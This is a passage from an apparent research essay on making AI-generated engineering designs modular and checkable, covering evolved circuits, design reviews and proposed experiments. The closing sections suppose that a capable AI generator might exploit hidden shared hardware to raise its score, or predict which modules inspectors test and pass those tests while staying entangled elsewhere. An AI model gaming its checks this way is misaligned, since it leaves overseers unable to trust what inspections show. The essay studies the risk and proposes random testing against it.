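Another objection is that modules can be opaque. Modularity limits how much of a design an opaque part can affect, but it doesn't explain how that part works. Thompson's tone discriminator has one input and one output, so an engineer could treat it as a module without knowing how it measures time. The module would need a stable temperature, and the engineer would have to test it as a unit. That may be acceptable if its job is easy to specify and something else can detect its failures.

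Some designs can be checked without being modular. The reviewers of the wind-turbine foundation examined its strength, stability, fatigue life and moorings, which all depend on the whole structure. The design system also kept a complete record of its calculations, so its developers could trace each figure the reviewers questioned to the step that produced it. For a passive structure with well-understood physics, good records and calculations may be more useful than separable parts.

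Constraints on the generator are most justified where one part has to work when another fails, as an alarm must. They are less justified inside a component that people will only ever test and replace as a whole. An engineer could therefore specify the boundaries that matter for safety and let the generator design freely within them, which would probably reduce performance less than requiring modules throughout.

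### Extending the results to more powerful generators

The experiments show that connection costs, encodings with a place for modules and, in some cases, changing goals can make small networks, circuits and programs more modular. In most of the tasks, the experimenters knew the subtasks in advance. The recent engineering systems are larger and use language models, but their designs were tested for whether they worked and met requirements, not whether their parts were separable. Applying the four constraints to powerful AI systems is therefore an extrapolation.

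A more capable AI design generator could produce designs that are more modular or less. An evolutionary algorithm has no concept of a power supply, so it arrives at designs that rely on a shared one through trial and error. A capable AI system could use engineering knowledge to recognize the problem and separate the supplies without being told to. It could also deliberately exploit the shared supply if that improved the score, and do so more effectively than a blind search.

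Yu and colleagues' system already uses the results of failed checks to revise its plans, which is useful when the checks measure what people care about. But a more capable generator that could predict which modules an inspector would clamp might produce a design that passed those tests and remained entangled elsewhere. Choosing the tests at random after the design is final would make this harder.

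Researchers could test much of this directly by giving a capable generator a task with known subtasks and hardware with a hidden path between the parts, such as a shared power supply. They would apply the four constraints separately and together, build the resulting designs, and clamp or replace one module at a time. They could then measure how often each constraint removes the hidden interaction, how often it removes only the visible connection, and how much it reduces performance.
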